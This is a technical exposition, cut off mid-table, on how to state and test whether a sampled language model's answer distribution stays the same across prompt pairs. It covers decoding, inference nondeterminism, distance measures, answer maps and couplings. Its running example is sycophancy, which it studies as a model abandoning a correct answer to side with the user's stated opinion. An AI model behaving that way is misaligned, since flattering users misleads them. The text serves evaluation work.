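# Invariance between the output distributions of sampled language models

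## Why two sampled answers cannot simply be compared

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes probabilities for what could come next and ordinarily draws its reply at random from them, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Many of the properties people want from a model are invariances, meaning that some feature of the prompt should make no difference to the answer. For example, the answer should stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and it usually should not depend on the user's opinion. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model drops a correct answer in favour of the user's.

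If a program always returns the same output for the same input, we can check an invariance by running the program on two inputs and comparing the outputs. This doesn't work for a sampled language model, because two replies can differ or match by chance. The requirement therefore has to be about the probabilities of the replies. Stating it precisely and checking whether a model meets it require probability theory, statistics and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

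### How a model draws a text

A model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen, a family of openly released models, has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, according to Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*. At each step the model processes the prompt together with whatever it has generated so far and computes one score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

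p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes scores for the longer text, and this repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end.

T is the *temperature*. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has probability 0.637 at T = 1, 0.869 at T = 0.5, and 0.453 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a separate instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which is called *greedy decoding*.

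*Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. With k = 2 in the toy example, the probabilities of the top two tokens rise from 0.637 and 0.202 to 0.759 and 0.241. Qwen recommends k = 20. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. All of these settings change the distribution, so they are part of the system under test, and the same weights at a different temperature are a different random process.

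The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. The distribution over all texts is too large to list in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of only 20 tokens.

### A prompt pair and its answers

Suppose one prompt is "Should a small firm move to a four-day week? Answer yes or no." and a second prompt adds "I think a small firm should not." before the question. These form a *prompt pair*, two prompts that differ only in something that is not supposed to change the answer. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how sycophancy varies with the prompt, builds such pairs from a neutral version of each situation and versions that add a short first-person line, such as one expressing high confidence or emotional pressure.

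Whoever compares the answers has to decide that the difference between the prompts should not matter, and that decision can be wrong. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, points out that the added words may contain valid evidence, in which case a changed answer can be a rational update. The bare opinion in the example provides little evidence, but a statement such as "I tried it for two years and lost half my clients" would provide a good deal.

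A pair can also differ in more than its author intended. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections placed before the model's answer with objections placed after it. In its two mildest sets of templates, only the early objection named a particular answer, so the two objections differed in content as well as timing. When Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named an answer, SycEval's ranking of early and late objections reversed in three of the five model set-ups they tested.

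Two replies can give the same answer in different words. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". An *answer map* removes such differences by using a fixed rule to assign each generated text to one of a finite list of answers. For the four-day week question, the list could be yes, no and other, where "other" includes refusals and unreadable replies so that every text is assigned an answer.

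The rule can be very simple. Gupta and colleagues read multiple-choice answers by exact string match. For free-form replies they used a second language model as judge, and its verdicts agreed with the majority of four human annotators at least as closely as the annotators agreed with one another. A judge that samples its verdicts is not a fixed rule, and its randomness would mix with that of the model under test. The auditor chooses the rule before testing, and every later claim is relative to it. For example, if the only categories are yes, no and other, the test cannot detect that the user's opinion made the replies curt.

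The map turns the distribution over texts into an *answer distribution*, the probability of each answer when the model samples its output for one prompt:

P(answer a) = the sum of the probabilities of all texts that the map sends to a

If "Yes." has probability 0.45, "Yes, if the clients agree." has 0.15, and all other affirmative texts together have 0.10, then the probability of a yes answer is their sum, 0.70. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the sum also covers every possible course of reasoning, but the result is still three probabilities, one for each kind of answer.

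### One draw from each prompt

Suppose the user's opinion has no effect whatever. For both prompts the answer is yes with probability 0.7 and no with probability 0.3. An auditor draws one answer to each prompt. Both are yes with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and both are no with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The answers therefore match with probability 0.58 and disagree with probability 0.42. In general, two independent draws from a distribution with probabilities pₐ disagree with probability

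1 − Σ pₐ²

which is 1/2 for an even split between two answers and 1 − 1/m for m equally likely ones. A test that demands matching answers would fail this perfectly invariant model 42% of the time.

This problem affects measures in current use. *BASIL* describes the frequency of switched answers as a common measure of sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter variant, which keeps only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped, then computes the share for which at least one stated wrong opinion flips the answer. That rule suits a deterministic model, but with sampling, each added opinion would inflate the rate. For example, if the model still answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time whichever opinion is stated, and the auditor tries three opinions, the chance of at least one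 "no" is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

A match is hardly better evidence. Suppose the opinion reverses the split from 70/30 to 30/70. One draw from each prompt then matches with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, compared with 0.58 if the opinion has no effect. A match therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "no effect" by about 1.4.

Even with many such pairs, a high match rate would not show that the two distributions are the same. For distributions p and q, the match rate equals Σ pₐqₐ, which for a fixed p is largest when q puts all its probability on p's most likely answer. If the added sentence moved the model from 70% yes to 100% yes, the match rate would be 70%, compared with 58% if the sentence had no effect, so a shift of 30 percentage points would look like an improvement in consistency.

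### Taking the likeliest answer

Comparing only the most likely answer to each prompt removes the randomness of sampling, but it can miss changes in the output distribution. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The most likely answer is still "yes", so a count of changed answers stays at zero. But "no" has become three times as likely, and among 10,000 people who ask the question, about 1,000 more will receive it.

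Near an even split, comparing the most likely answers can instead exaggerate a small change. A shift from 51/49 to 49/51 reverses the most likely answer, although each probability moves by only 0.02. The comparison therefore flags this shift but misses the change of 0.10. Gupta and colleagues avoided greedy decoding because it can miss real changes, and drew 20 replies per question and condition at temperature 0.7. If a model switches to the user's wrong answer on 20% of draws, its most likely reply is still the right one, so an auditor who uses greedy decoding records a switch rate of 0%.

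Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer because it picks the most likely *token* at each step. Suppose a reply opens with "Yes" with probability 0.40, "No" with probability 0.35 and "Probably" with probability 0.25, and that "Probably" is always followed by "not". Greedy decoding answers yes, even though the total probability of a no is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

Some current models do not let users adjust how answers are sampled. According to documentation from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. Anyone testing these models through OpenRouter therefore has to use the decoding the provider has chosen.

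### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding, where it is available, does not guarantee the same reply to a prompt every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

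The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which its numerical routines add numbers depends on the size of the batch. The logits for one user's prompt therefore vary slightly with how many other requests the server is handling. If the two highest logits are nearly equal, this variation can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. When He and colleagues substituted routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test, a workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of their two deterministic versions.

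Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured where such swaps occur. They compared 32,640 token choices by a Qwen model with half a billion parameters at batch sizes 1 and 32, and 62 differed. In all 62, the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. At temperature 1, the 51/49 split has a logit gap of ln(51/49) ≈ 0.04, which is within that range, while a 95/5 split has a gap of about 2.9. So at the near-ties where greedy decoding overreacts to a changed prompt, its answer can also change when the prompt stays the same.

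Sixty-two in 32,640 is about one choice in 500, but a long reply contains hundreds of choices. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of generated sequences differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. After Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty retrained the model to widen its gaps, 38.1% still did. They also found combinations of text length and batch size at which the variation vanished, so an auditor who happened to test at one of them would conclude that the model is deterministic.

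An answer map absorbs some of this, since a coarse enough map would send both of Feynman's birthplaces to the same answer. But the noise also affects the probabilities a sampler draws from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several types of processor and batch sizes and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8, the range that includes a 70/30 question. The variation also depends on the number format. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the top token's probability fluctuated several times more in bfloat16 than in float16, which uses more of its 16 bits for precision. Fixing the random seed does not guarantee exact repetition either. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reran generations with a shared seed and found that over 98%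 of tokens matched, so a long text can still diverge.

The simplest treatment is to count the server's state as one more source of randomness. The answer distribution then gives the probability of each answer from the model as users reach it, including the effects of traffic. The auditor should therefore alternate requests for the two prompts, because sending one at night and the other at midday would compare two levels of traffic as well as two prompts.

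### Comparing the distributions

A workable requirement is that the answer distributions for the two prompts be equal, or close, with no condition on individual replies. Rauba and colleagues state the equality version as a statistical hypothesis that the original and altered prompts produce the same distribution of outputs. They define a system's sensitivity to the alteration as a measure of discrepancy between those two distributions.

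Exact equality is too strict a requirement for most pairs. An extra sentence shifts the logits slightly, so the probabilities will rarely match exactly, even when no user could notice the difference. A usable specification therefore sets a *tolerance*, the largest distance it allows between the two answer distributions. For a yes-or-no question, the distance can be the change in the probability of yes. A tolerance of 0.05 gives the following results for the cases above.

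| Probability of yes, first and second prompt | Chance that one draw from each disagrees | Does the likeliest answer change? | Change in probability of yes | Within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 42% | no | 0 | yes |
| 0.70 and 1.00 | 30% | no | 0.30 | no |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 18.5% | no | 0.10 | no |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 50% | yes | 0.02 | yes |

In these four cases, the most-likely-answer test gives the correct result only for the first. The two pairs that disagree least often are the two that violate the tolerance. Once the list has three or more answers, a single difference no longer describes the gap between two distributions, and the choice of distance starts to affect which models pass.

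## Choosing a distance and stating the bound

Suppose the four-day week question has three possible answers. The neutral prompt gets yes with probability 0.70, no with 0.25 and other with 0.05. Adding "I think a small firm should not" changes these to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. Let P be the first answer distribution and Q the second. Each probability has moved by a different amount, so a specification needs a rule for turning the changes into one number. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten such rules and the inequalities that connect them. Total variation distance, KL divergence and the ratio bound matter most here. They usually give similar results when common answers change, but their results can differ enormously when rare ones do.

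### Total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event, where an event is any set of answers:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

In the example, the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.08 + 0.02) = 0.10. The two formulas agree because the event with the largest difference contains every answer that became less likely. Here that is only "yes", whose probability fell by 0.10, as much as the other two rose combined. If there are only two answers, the distance is the change in the probability of "yes". Gibbs and Su warn that some authors leave out the factor of ½, so a tolerance of 0.10 in a paper that omits it is the same as 0.05 in one that includes it.

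A bound on total variation caps the change in the rate of every event, so whoever writes the specification doesn't have to guess which events will matter. It also caps changes in averages. In the example, if a grader scores each answer between 0 and 1, the mean score can move by at most 0.10. The mathematics paper *Low Moments, Small Balls and Star Discrepancy* (2026) states the general version, which holds for any bounded function of the outcome.

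The distance also limits how well anyone can tell the two prompts apart. Suppose a fair coin picks the prompt, and an observer who knows P and Q sees one answer and guesses which prompt the model received. The best strategy is to guess the neutral prompt after a yes and the other prompt after anything else. This succeeds with probability ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.55, five percentage points better than a blind guess. In general, no strategy can succeed with probability greater than (1 + TV)/2. Price and colleagues state this result as the smallest possible error, (1 − TV)/2.

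### KL divergence

KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give to an answer drawn from the first:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

For the example, this is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.33) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.07), or about 0.108 − 0.069 − 0.017 = 0.022. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural.

This number measures how quickly evidence builds up. Each independent answer to the neutral prompt raises the observer's log-odds in favour of that prompt by 0.022 on average. An observer who starts at even odds needs about 138 answers before the expected log-odds correspond to 20 to 1.

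KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping P and Q in the example changes it only from 0.0217 to 0.0227, but the two directions can be much further apart, and either can be infinite. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is (0.65, 0.29, 0.06) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.0055 nats. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Yang and colleagues compute both KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence for their prompt pairs.

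Neither number directly gives the change in any answer's rate, but *Pinsker's inequality* converts KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

In the example, the right-hand side is √(0.0217 / 2) ≈ 0.104, which is close to the true distance of 0.10. Applying the inequality to both terms of the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives TV ≤ √(2 JS), a bound of about 0.105.

Total variation distance gives no equally general upper bound on KL divergence. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the bound KL ≤ (2/η) TV², which holds when every answer has probability at least η under Q. The smallest probability under Q is 0.07, so the bound is 0.29, about 13 times the true KL divergence. As η approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, so a small total variation distance is compatible with any KL divergence.

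### Ratio bounds

A ratio bound requires that no event be more than a fixed factor likelier under one prompt than under the other. Writing the factor as e^ε, the condition for every event E is

P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) and Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E)

It's enough to check single answers, because a group of answers cannot have a more extreme ratio than its most extreme member. In the example, the absolute log-ratios are 0.15 for "yes", 0.28 for "no" and 0.34 for "other". The smallest ε that works is therefore ln(0.07/0.05) ≈ 0.34, a factor of 1.4. It comes from "other", the answer that contributes least to the total variation distance.

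This condition comes from *differential privacy*, a standard for releasing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one record. There, P and Q are the distributions of the published output for two databases that differ in a single record. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) shows that a ratio bound also caps total variation at 1 − e^−ε. For the example, this cap is 0.29, which is correct but loose.

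A common relaxation adds a slack term δ:

P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ, and the same with P and Q exchanged

Allowing δ = 0.04 in the example lowers the required factor from 1.4 to 1.2. The tightest event is then "no or other", which has probability 0.40 under Q and 0.30 under P, and 0.40 − 1.2 × 0.30 = 0.04. When ε = 0, the factor is 1 and the condition becomes P(E) − Q(E) ≤ δ, so the smallest possible δ is the total variation distance. The relaxed bound therefore ranges from a limit on ratios alone (δ = 0) to a limit on differences alone (ε = 0).

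Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, describe δ as the probability that the protection fails. They give the example of an algorithm that almost always outputs 0 but, with probability δ, outputs something that identifies the database. This algorithm still satisfies the relaxed bound with ε = 0, so they suggest thinking of δ as extremely small, around 10⁻⁸, with ε around 0.1.

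### Where the distances part

A prompt might ask whether a patient may take a certain medicine, and the answer list might include a fourth category for replies that recommend a dangerous dose. Suppose this category has probability 0.0001 under the first prompt and 0 under the second. The probability of yes is then 0.0001 lower under the first prompt, and the other probabilities are the same under both. The last column of the table shows what happens if the dangerous category has probability one in a million under the second prompt instead of 0.

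| Measure | Four-day week example | Dangerous dose: 0.0001 and 0 | Dangerous dose: 0.0001 and 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| KL, first to second | 0.022 | infinite | 0.00036 |
| KL, second to first | 0.023 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0055 | 0.000035 | 0.000032 |
| Largest log-ratio | 0.34 | infinite | 4.6 |

Both medicine cases would fall within any practical tolerance on total variation. But if a million patients asked, about 100 would get a dangerous recommendation with the first wording, compared with none or about one with the second, depending on the case. A ratio bound rules out both cases unless δ is at least about 0.0001.

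KL divergence is a poor substitute for the ratio bound here. It is infinite when the second probability is exactly zero, but a hundredfold difference between two positive probabilities adds almost nothing, because the log-ratio is weighted by the first probability, which is only 0.0001. If the two distributions are swapped, the divergence is tiny in both cases. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a small KL divergence that the ratio bound holds for rare answers.

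Probabilities of exactly zero are common in practice because top-k and top-p sampling remove most of the vocabulary, and the tokens that remain can differ between two prompts. Price and colleagues point out that even changing k from 20 to 30, or censoring swear words, makes the KL divergence infinite. They recommend total variation partly for this reason, since it measures only how much probability moves.

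For answers that are common under both prompts, total variation is the easiest distance to interpret and the safest default. If the specification concerns a rare and serious answer, a ratio bound is a better fit, but Gilbert and McMillan prove that no one can verify such a bound from samples alone without slack. A separate ceiling on the probability of the serious answer under each prompt may be more practical.

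### From single tokens to whole texts

An auditor who can read the model's probabilities sees them for one token at a time, not for whole texts. KL divergence makes it easy to get from one to the other. Because a text's probability is a product of token probabilities, the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts is a sum with one term for each token. Averaging over texts drawn from the first prompt gives the *chain rule*:

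KL(texts) = Σₜ E[ KL(next-token distributions at step t) ]

The average E is over prefixes, the beginnings of texts, that the model generates under the first prompt. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the proof for two models given the same prompt, and the same steps work for one model given two prompts. An auditor can therefore generate a reply to the first prompt, compute the KL divergence between the next-token distributions under the two prompts at each position, and sum the results. The average of this sum over many replies estimates the KL divergence between the full text distributions.

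Total variation has no such rule. Suppose each token is independent of the others and has a total variation distance of exactly 0.01 between the prompts. Here are two ways this can happen over 100 tokens:

- Under the first prompt each position has a 1% chance of a particular token that never occurs under the second. One occurrence reveals the prompt, so the distance between the texts is the chance of at least one, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.
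- Under the first prompt each position has a particular token with probability 0.505, and under the second with probability 0.495. Only the number of occurrences carries any information, and chance variation in that number mostly hides the difference. The distance between the texts is about 0.08.

The per-token distances are identical, yet one pair of text distributions is about eight times as far apart as the other. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) states that total variation "does not tensorise, even approximately", meaning that the distances for independent parts do not determine the distance for the whole. The distance for the whole is at least the largest of the parts' distances and at most their sum, which here allows anything from 0.01 to 1. In *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, Kontorovich (2024) raises the lower limit, up to a constant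 factor, to the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which is 0.1 here. He also proves that any estimate using only the parts' distances must leave a gap of roughly √n for n parts in the worst case.

The order of the steps matters when bounding the total variation distance between text distributions. In the 0.505 case, each token's KL divergence is about 0.0002 nats. Adding these over the text gives 0.02, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the distance at 0.10, close to the true 0.08. Converting each token's divergence to total variation before adding gives a bound of 1, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1.

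*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such bounds to compare a model with an updated version of itself. It uses this slower growth but also keeps a direct total variation bound. Pinsker's inequality is loose when the difference lies in a few tokens. For the 1% token, even the finite direction of the KL divergence is 0.01 nats per token, so the inequality gives a per-token bound of 0.07 when the actual distance is 0.01.

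Longer texts also give the differences more room to build up. *VeriCache* (2026), a paper on compressing the working memory that a model keeps while it generates text, notes that if the average KL divergence per token stays above some floor, the divergence between texts grows at least in proportion to their length. At 0.002 nats per token, 1,000 tokens give 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then says only that total variation is at most 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares with it, still gives a limit below 1:

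TV ≤ √(1 − e^−KL)

This bound is 0.93 at 2 nats and 0.146 at the worked example's 0.022 nats, so Pinsker's inequality is the better choice for small divergences.

The distance between whole texts can be large even when hardly anything has changed. Price and colleagues ran one small Qwen model, with identical weights, on two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. For 500-token replies to a request for a story about a robot learning to paint, they estimated a total variation distance of 0.586. About half of it came from texts containing a token that one of the programs had cut from its top 20. Comparing two prompts adds a difference in wording to numerical effects like these, so for long replies almost every pair would probably fail a tolerance of 0.05 on whole texts, including pairs whose answers never change.

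### From texts to answers

An answer map cannot increase the distance between two distributions. For total variation, this follows from the definition. Each set of answers corresponds to the set of texts that map into it, so the largest difference in probability over sets of answers cannot exceed the largest difference over sets of texts. KL divergence has the same property, called the *data-processing inequality*. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) derives it from a standard inequality for sums of logarithms.

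Suppose the model replies "Yes." with probability 0.60 and "Yes, certainly." with probability 0.10 under the neutral prompt, and with probabilities 0.20 and 0.50 under the other prompt. All other replies have the same probabilities under both. The distance between the text distributions is 0.40, but the answer yes has probability 0.70 under both prompts, so the distance between the answer distributions is zero.

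A bound on the text distributions therefore holds for every answer map, including maps invented later. A violation found after applying a map is also a violation for the texts. But a pass after applying a map is no evidence about the texts, and a coarser list of answers can make a pass easier. In the four-day week example, merging "yes" with "other" reduces the total variation distance from 0.10 to 0.08, while merging "no" with "other" leaves it at 0.10. An auditor could therefore turn a failure into a pass by choosing the categories after seeing the results.

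Dwork and colleagues note that a bound on total variation still holds after any later processing, even if it is random, and so does the ratio bound. If a language model judges the replies and is given only the reply, not the prompt, its sampled verdicts therefore cannot create a difference between two prompts, but they can hide one. For example, if the judge swaps yes and no on a random 10% of replies, a true difference of 0.10 in the probability of yes becomes 0.08, which would meet a tolerance of 0.09.

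### Which prompt pairs the bound covers

For a distance D and a tolerance τ, the output distributions for two prompts x and x′ count as invariant if D(Pₓ, Pₓ′) ≤ τ. People usually want a claim about many pairs. The strongest option is to require the condition for every pair in a stated set, which fails if even one pair's distance exceeds τ.

A weaker requirement limits the average distance over pairs drawn at random from some source, such as a log of users' questions. Yang and colleagues average KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences in this way and compare the results with the averages for harmless paraphrases. The average can be small even when some failures are severe. If the user's opinion has no effect on 95 questions in 100 and completely reverses the answer to the other five, the average total variation distance is 0.05. An average of τ allows up to a fraction τ/t of the pairs to have a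 distance of at least t, so an average of 0.01 still allows one pair in ten to reach 0.10. With KL divergence, a single infinite value also makes the average infinite.

Another option is to require the tolerance for all but a small fraction γ of random pairs:

Pr( D(Pₓ, Pₓ′) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − γ

Gilbert and McMillan discuss the corresponding relaxation of differential privacy, called *random* differential privacy. They distinguish γ, which permits failures on unlikely inputs, from the slack δ, which permits failures on unlikely outputs. A specification can use both. With γ = 0.01, the guarantee doesn't limit how badly the model behaves on the worst 1% of pairs. The guarantee also depends on the source of the pairs and offers little protection against someone who searches for the bad ones.

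Pooling the answers before comparing them is an even weaker test than averaging the distances between pairs, though the two can look similar. Suppose an added opinion raises the probability of yes by 0.30 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.30 on the other half. The overall share of yes answers doesn't change, so the distance between the pooled distributions is zero, while the average distance between pairs is 0.30. If every pair is within τ, so are the pooled distributions, but the converse fails. Dwork and colleagues make this objection to *statistical parity*, the requirement that two groups of people receive the same overall distribution of outcomes.

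In some cases only one direction of change matters. For sycophancy the requirement might be that stating an opinion must not raise the probability of the answer it favours by more than τ:

Q(favoured answer) ≤ P(favoured answer) + τ

In the four-day week example, the user favours "no", and the probability of that answer rises by 0.08, from 0.25 to 0.33. The pair passes a one-sided tolerance of 0.09 but fails a total variation tolerance of 0.09, because the probability of "yes" fell by 0.10. A model that reacts to the user's opinion by contradicting it would also pass the one-sided bound, so that bound suits someone who worries about flattery but not someone who wants invariance. Yang and colleagues use regression when a change to the prompt has two opposite versions, because KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence measure the size of an effect but not its direction.

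### Chains of edits

Two prompts may be several edits apart. Someone might reword a question, then add a greeting, then add an opinion. If each step moves the probability of an event by at most τ, three steps move it by at most 3τ. Total variation therefore satisfies the *triangle inequality*:

TV(P, R) ≤ TV(P, Q) + TV(Q, R)

If each edit to a prompt can shift the output distribution by up to 0.05, three edits can shift it by up to 0.15, and after 20 edits the bound guarantees nothing. Keeping the output distributions of distant prompts within 0.05 of each other therefore requires testing those prompts directly or setting a smaller tolerance per edit.

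The triangle inequality can also reduce the number of comparisons. To show that 20 wordings of a question are all within 0.05 of one another, an auditor can compare one wording with each of the other 19 instead of comparing all 190 pairs. If each of those 19 distances is at most 0.025, any two wordings are at most 0.05 apart. This stricter threshold may reject a set that comparing all pairs would accept.

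For ratio bounds, the values of ε add up: two steps with (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) give a factor of e^(ε₁+ε₂) and a slack of δ₁ + e^ε₁ δ₂. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If the probability of yes goes from 50% to 10% and then to 1%, the two steps have divergences of 0.51 and 0.14, but the divergence between the first and last distributions is 1.61. An auditor with a KL bound for each edit can use Pinsker's inequality to convert them to bounds on total variation distance, then add those.

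The permitted failure rates also add up. If each of three edits breaks its tolerance on at most 1% of prompts, the whole chain can break the combined tolerance on up to 3%. This 3% limit holds only if the auditor measured each later edit on prompts that already contained the earlier ones.

### A separate tolerance for every pair

A single τ treats all pairs alike, though a comma and a stated opinion hardly call for the same tolerance. Dwork and colleagues proposed a more flexible condition in their work on fairness, and it is a close early precedent for the specifications in question here. They consider a classifier that makes random decisions about people, for example about which credit card advertisement each person sees. M(x) is the distribution over outcomes for person x, and the condition for every two people x and y is

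D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D is either total variation or the largest log-ratio. The function d measures how different two people are for the task, so two applicants with the same creditworthiness should have a d near zero even if they differ in other ways. If x and y are prompts instead of people, d(x, y) is the tolerance for that pair. When D is total variation, using one tolerance τ for a fixed list of pairs is the special case in which d equals τ for pairs on the list and 1 for all others. Setting d to 1 leaves those other pairs unconstrained, because total variation never exceeds 1.

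The condition does not specify how to obtain d, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose d or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

Differential privacy, which is older, fits the same formula. There x and y are databases, D is the largest log-ratio, and d(x, y) is ε times the number of records in which they differ. For prompts, ε times the number of changed words would be a poor d, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a question and a complete rewording can preserve it. It would, however, match the way tolerances add up along a chain of edits.

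Dwork and colleagues observe that a classifier can always satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same distribution over outcomes. They therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy it, which they can compute by linear programming. Similarly, a language model that refuses every request has a distance of zero for every prompt pair, so a specification for a language model needs a requirement on the quality of the answers as well as a bound on their distance.

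## Comparing two prompts under shared randomness

Draws from two identical 70/30 answer distributions disagree 42% of the time only because each draw uses its own random numbers. If the answer is a single token and both runs use the same random numbers, they always give the same answer. If the two probabilities differ slightly, the runs occasionally disagree, and the rate of disagreement is an upper bound on the total variation distance.

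### Couplings

A *coupling* of two distributions P and Q is a way of drawing a pair (a, b) so that a on its own follows P and b on its own follows Q. The definition doesn't specify how a and b depend on each other, so drawing them independently is one coupling among many.

No coupling can disagree less often than the total variation distance. Take any event E. If a is in E and b is not, then a and b differ, so

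P(E) − Q(E) = Pr[a ∈ E] − Pr[b ∈ E] ≤ Pr[a ∈ E and b ∉ E] ≤ Pr[a ≠ b]

This holds for every event, including the one with the largest difference in probability. Therefore TV(P, Q) ≤ Pr[a ≠ b].

There is always a coupling that reaches this limit. Suppose the model answers a multiple-choice question with A, B or C, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the first prompt and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) under the second. The total variation distance is 0.10. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, describe the standard recipe:

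1. Draw a from P.
2. Set b = a with probability min(1, q/p), where p and q are the probabilities of that answer under P and Q.
3. Otherwise, draw b from the answers that are likelier under Q, in proportion to how much their probability rose.

In the example, B and C always carry over. A carries over with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and otherwise becomes C. The second answer is then A with probability 0.4, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, as required. The two answers differ with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so they agree 90% of the time. Independent draws agree only 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 35% of the time.

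A tolerance of 0.05 on total variation therefore means that the two prompts can be run with shared randomness so that their answers differ at most 5% of the time.

### One noise vector, two prompts

The recipe needs both distributions at once. The *Gumbel-max trick* comes close to the same agreement, and each run needs only its own distribution:

1. For each possible token i, draw a random number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ).
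2. For the first prompt, add gᵢ to ln pᵢ and output the token with the largest total.
3. For the second prompt, add the same gᵢ to ln qᵢ and output the token with the largest total.

Each run on its own is an exact sample. The quantity −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like a random waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ, and the token with the largest total has the shortest waiting time. The chance that token i comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is pᵢ because the rates sum to 1. The sampler can also use the logits divided by the temperature in place of ln pᵢ, since the two differ by the same constant for every token.

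Many systems already sample this way. Karvonen and colleagues report that vLLM does. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, does too.

Here are two draws for the multiple-choice example:

| Noise for A, B, C | Totals under first prompt | Totals under second prompt | Answers |
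|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, −0.19, 0.37 | −0.02, −1.39, −1.24 | −0.24, −1.39, −0.84 | A and A |
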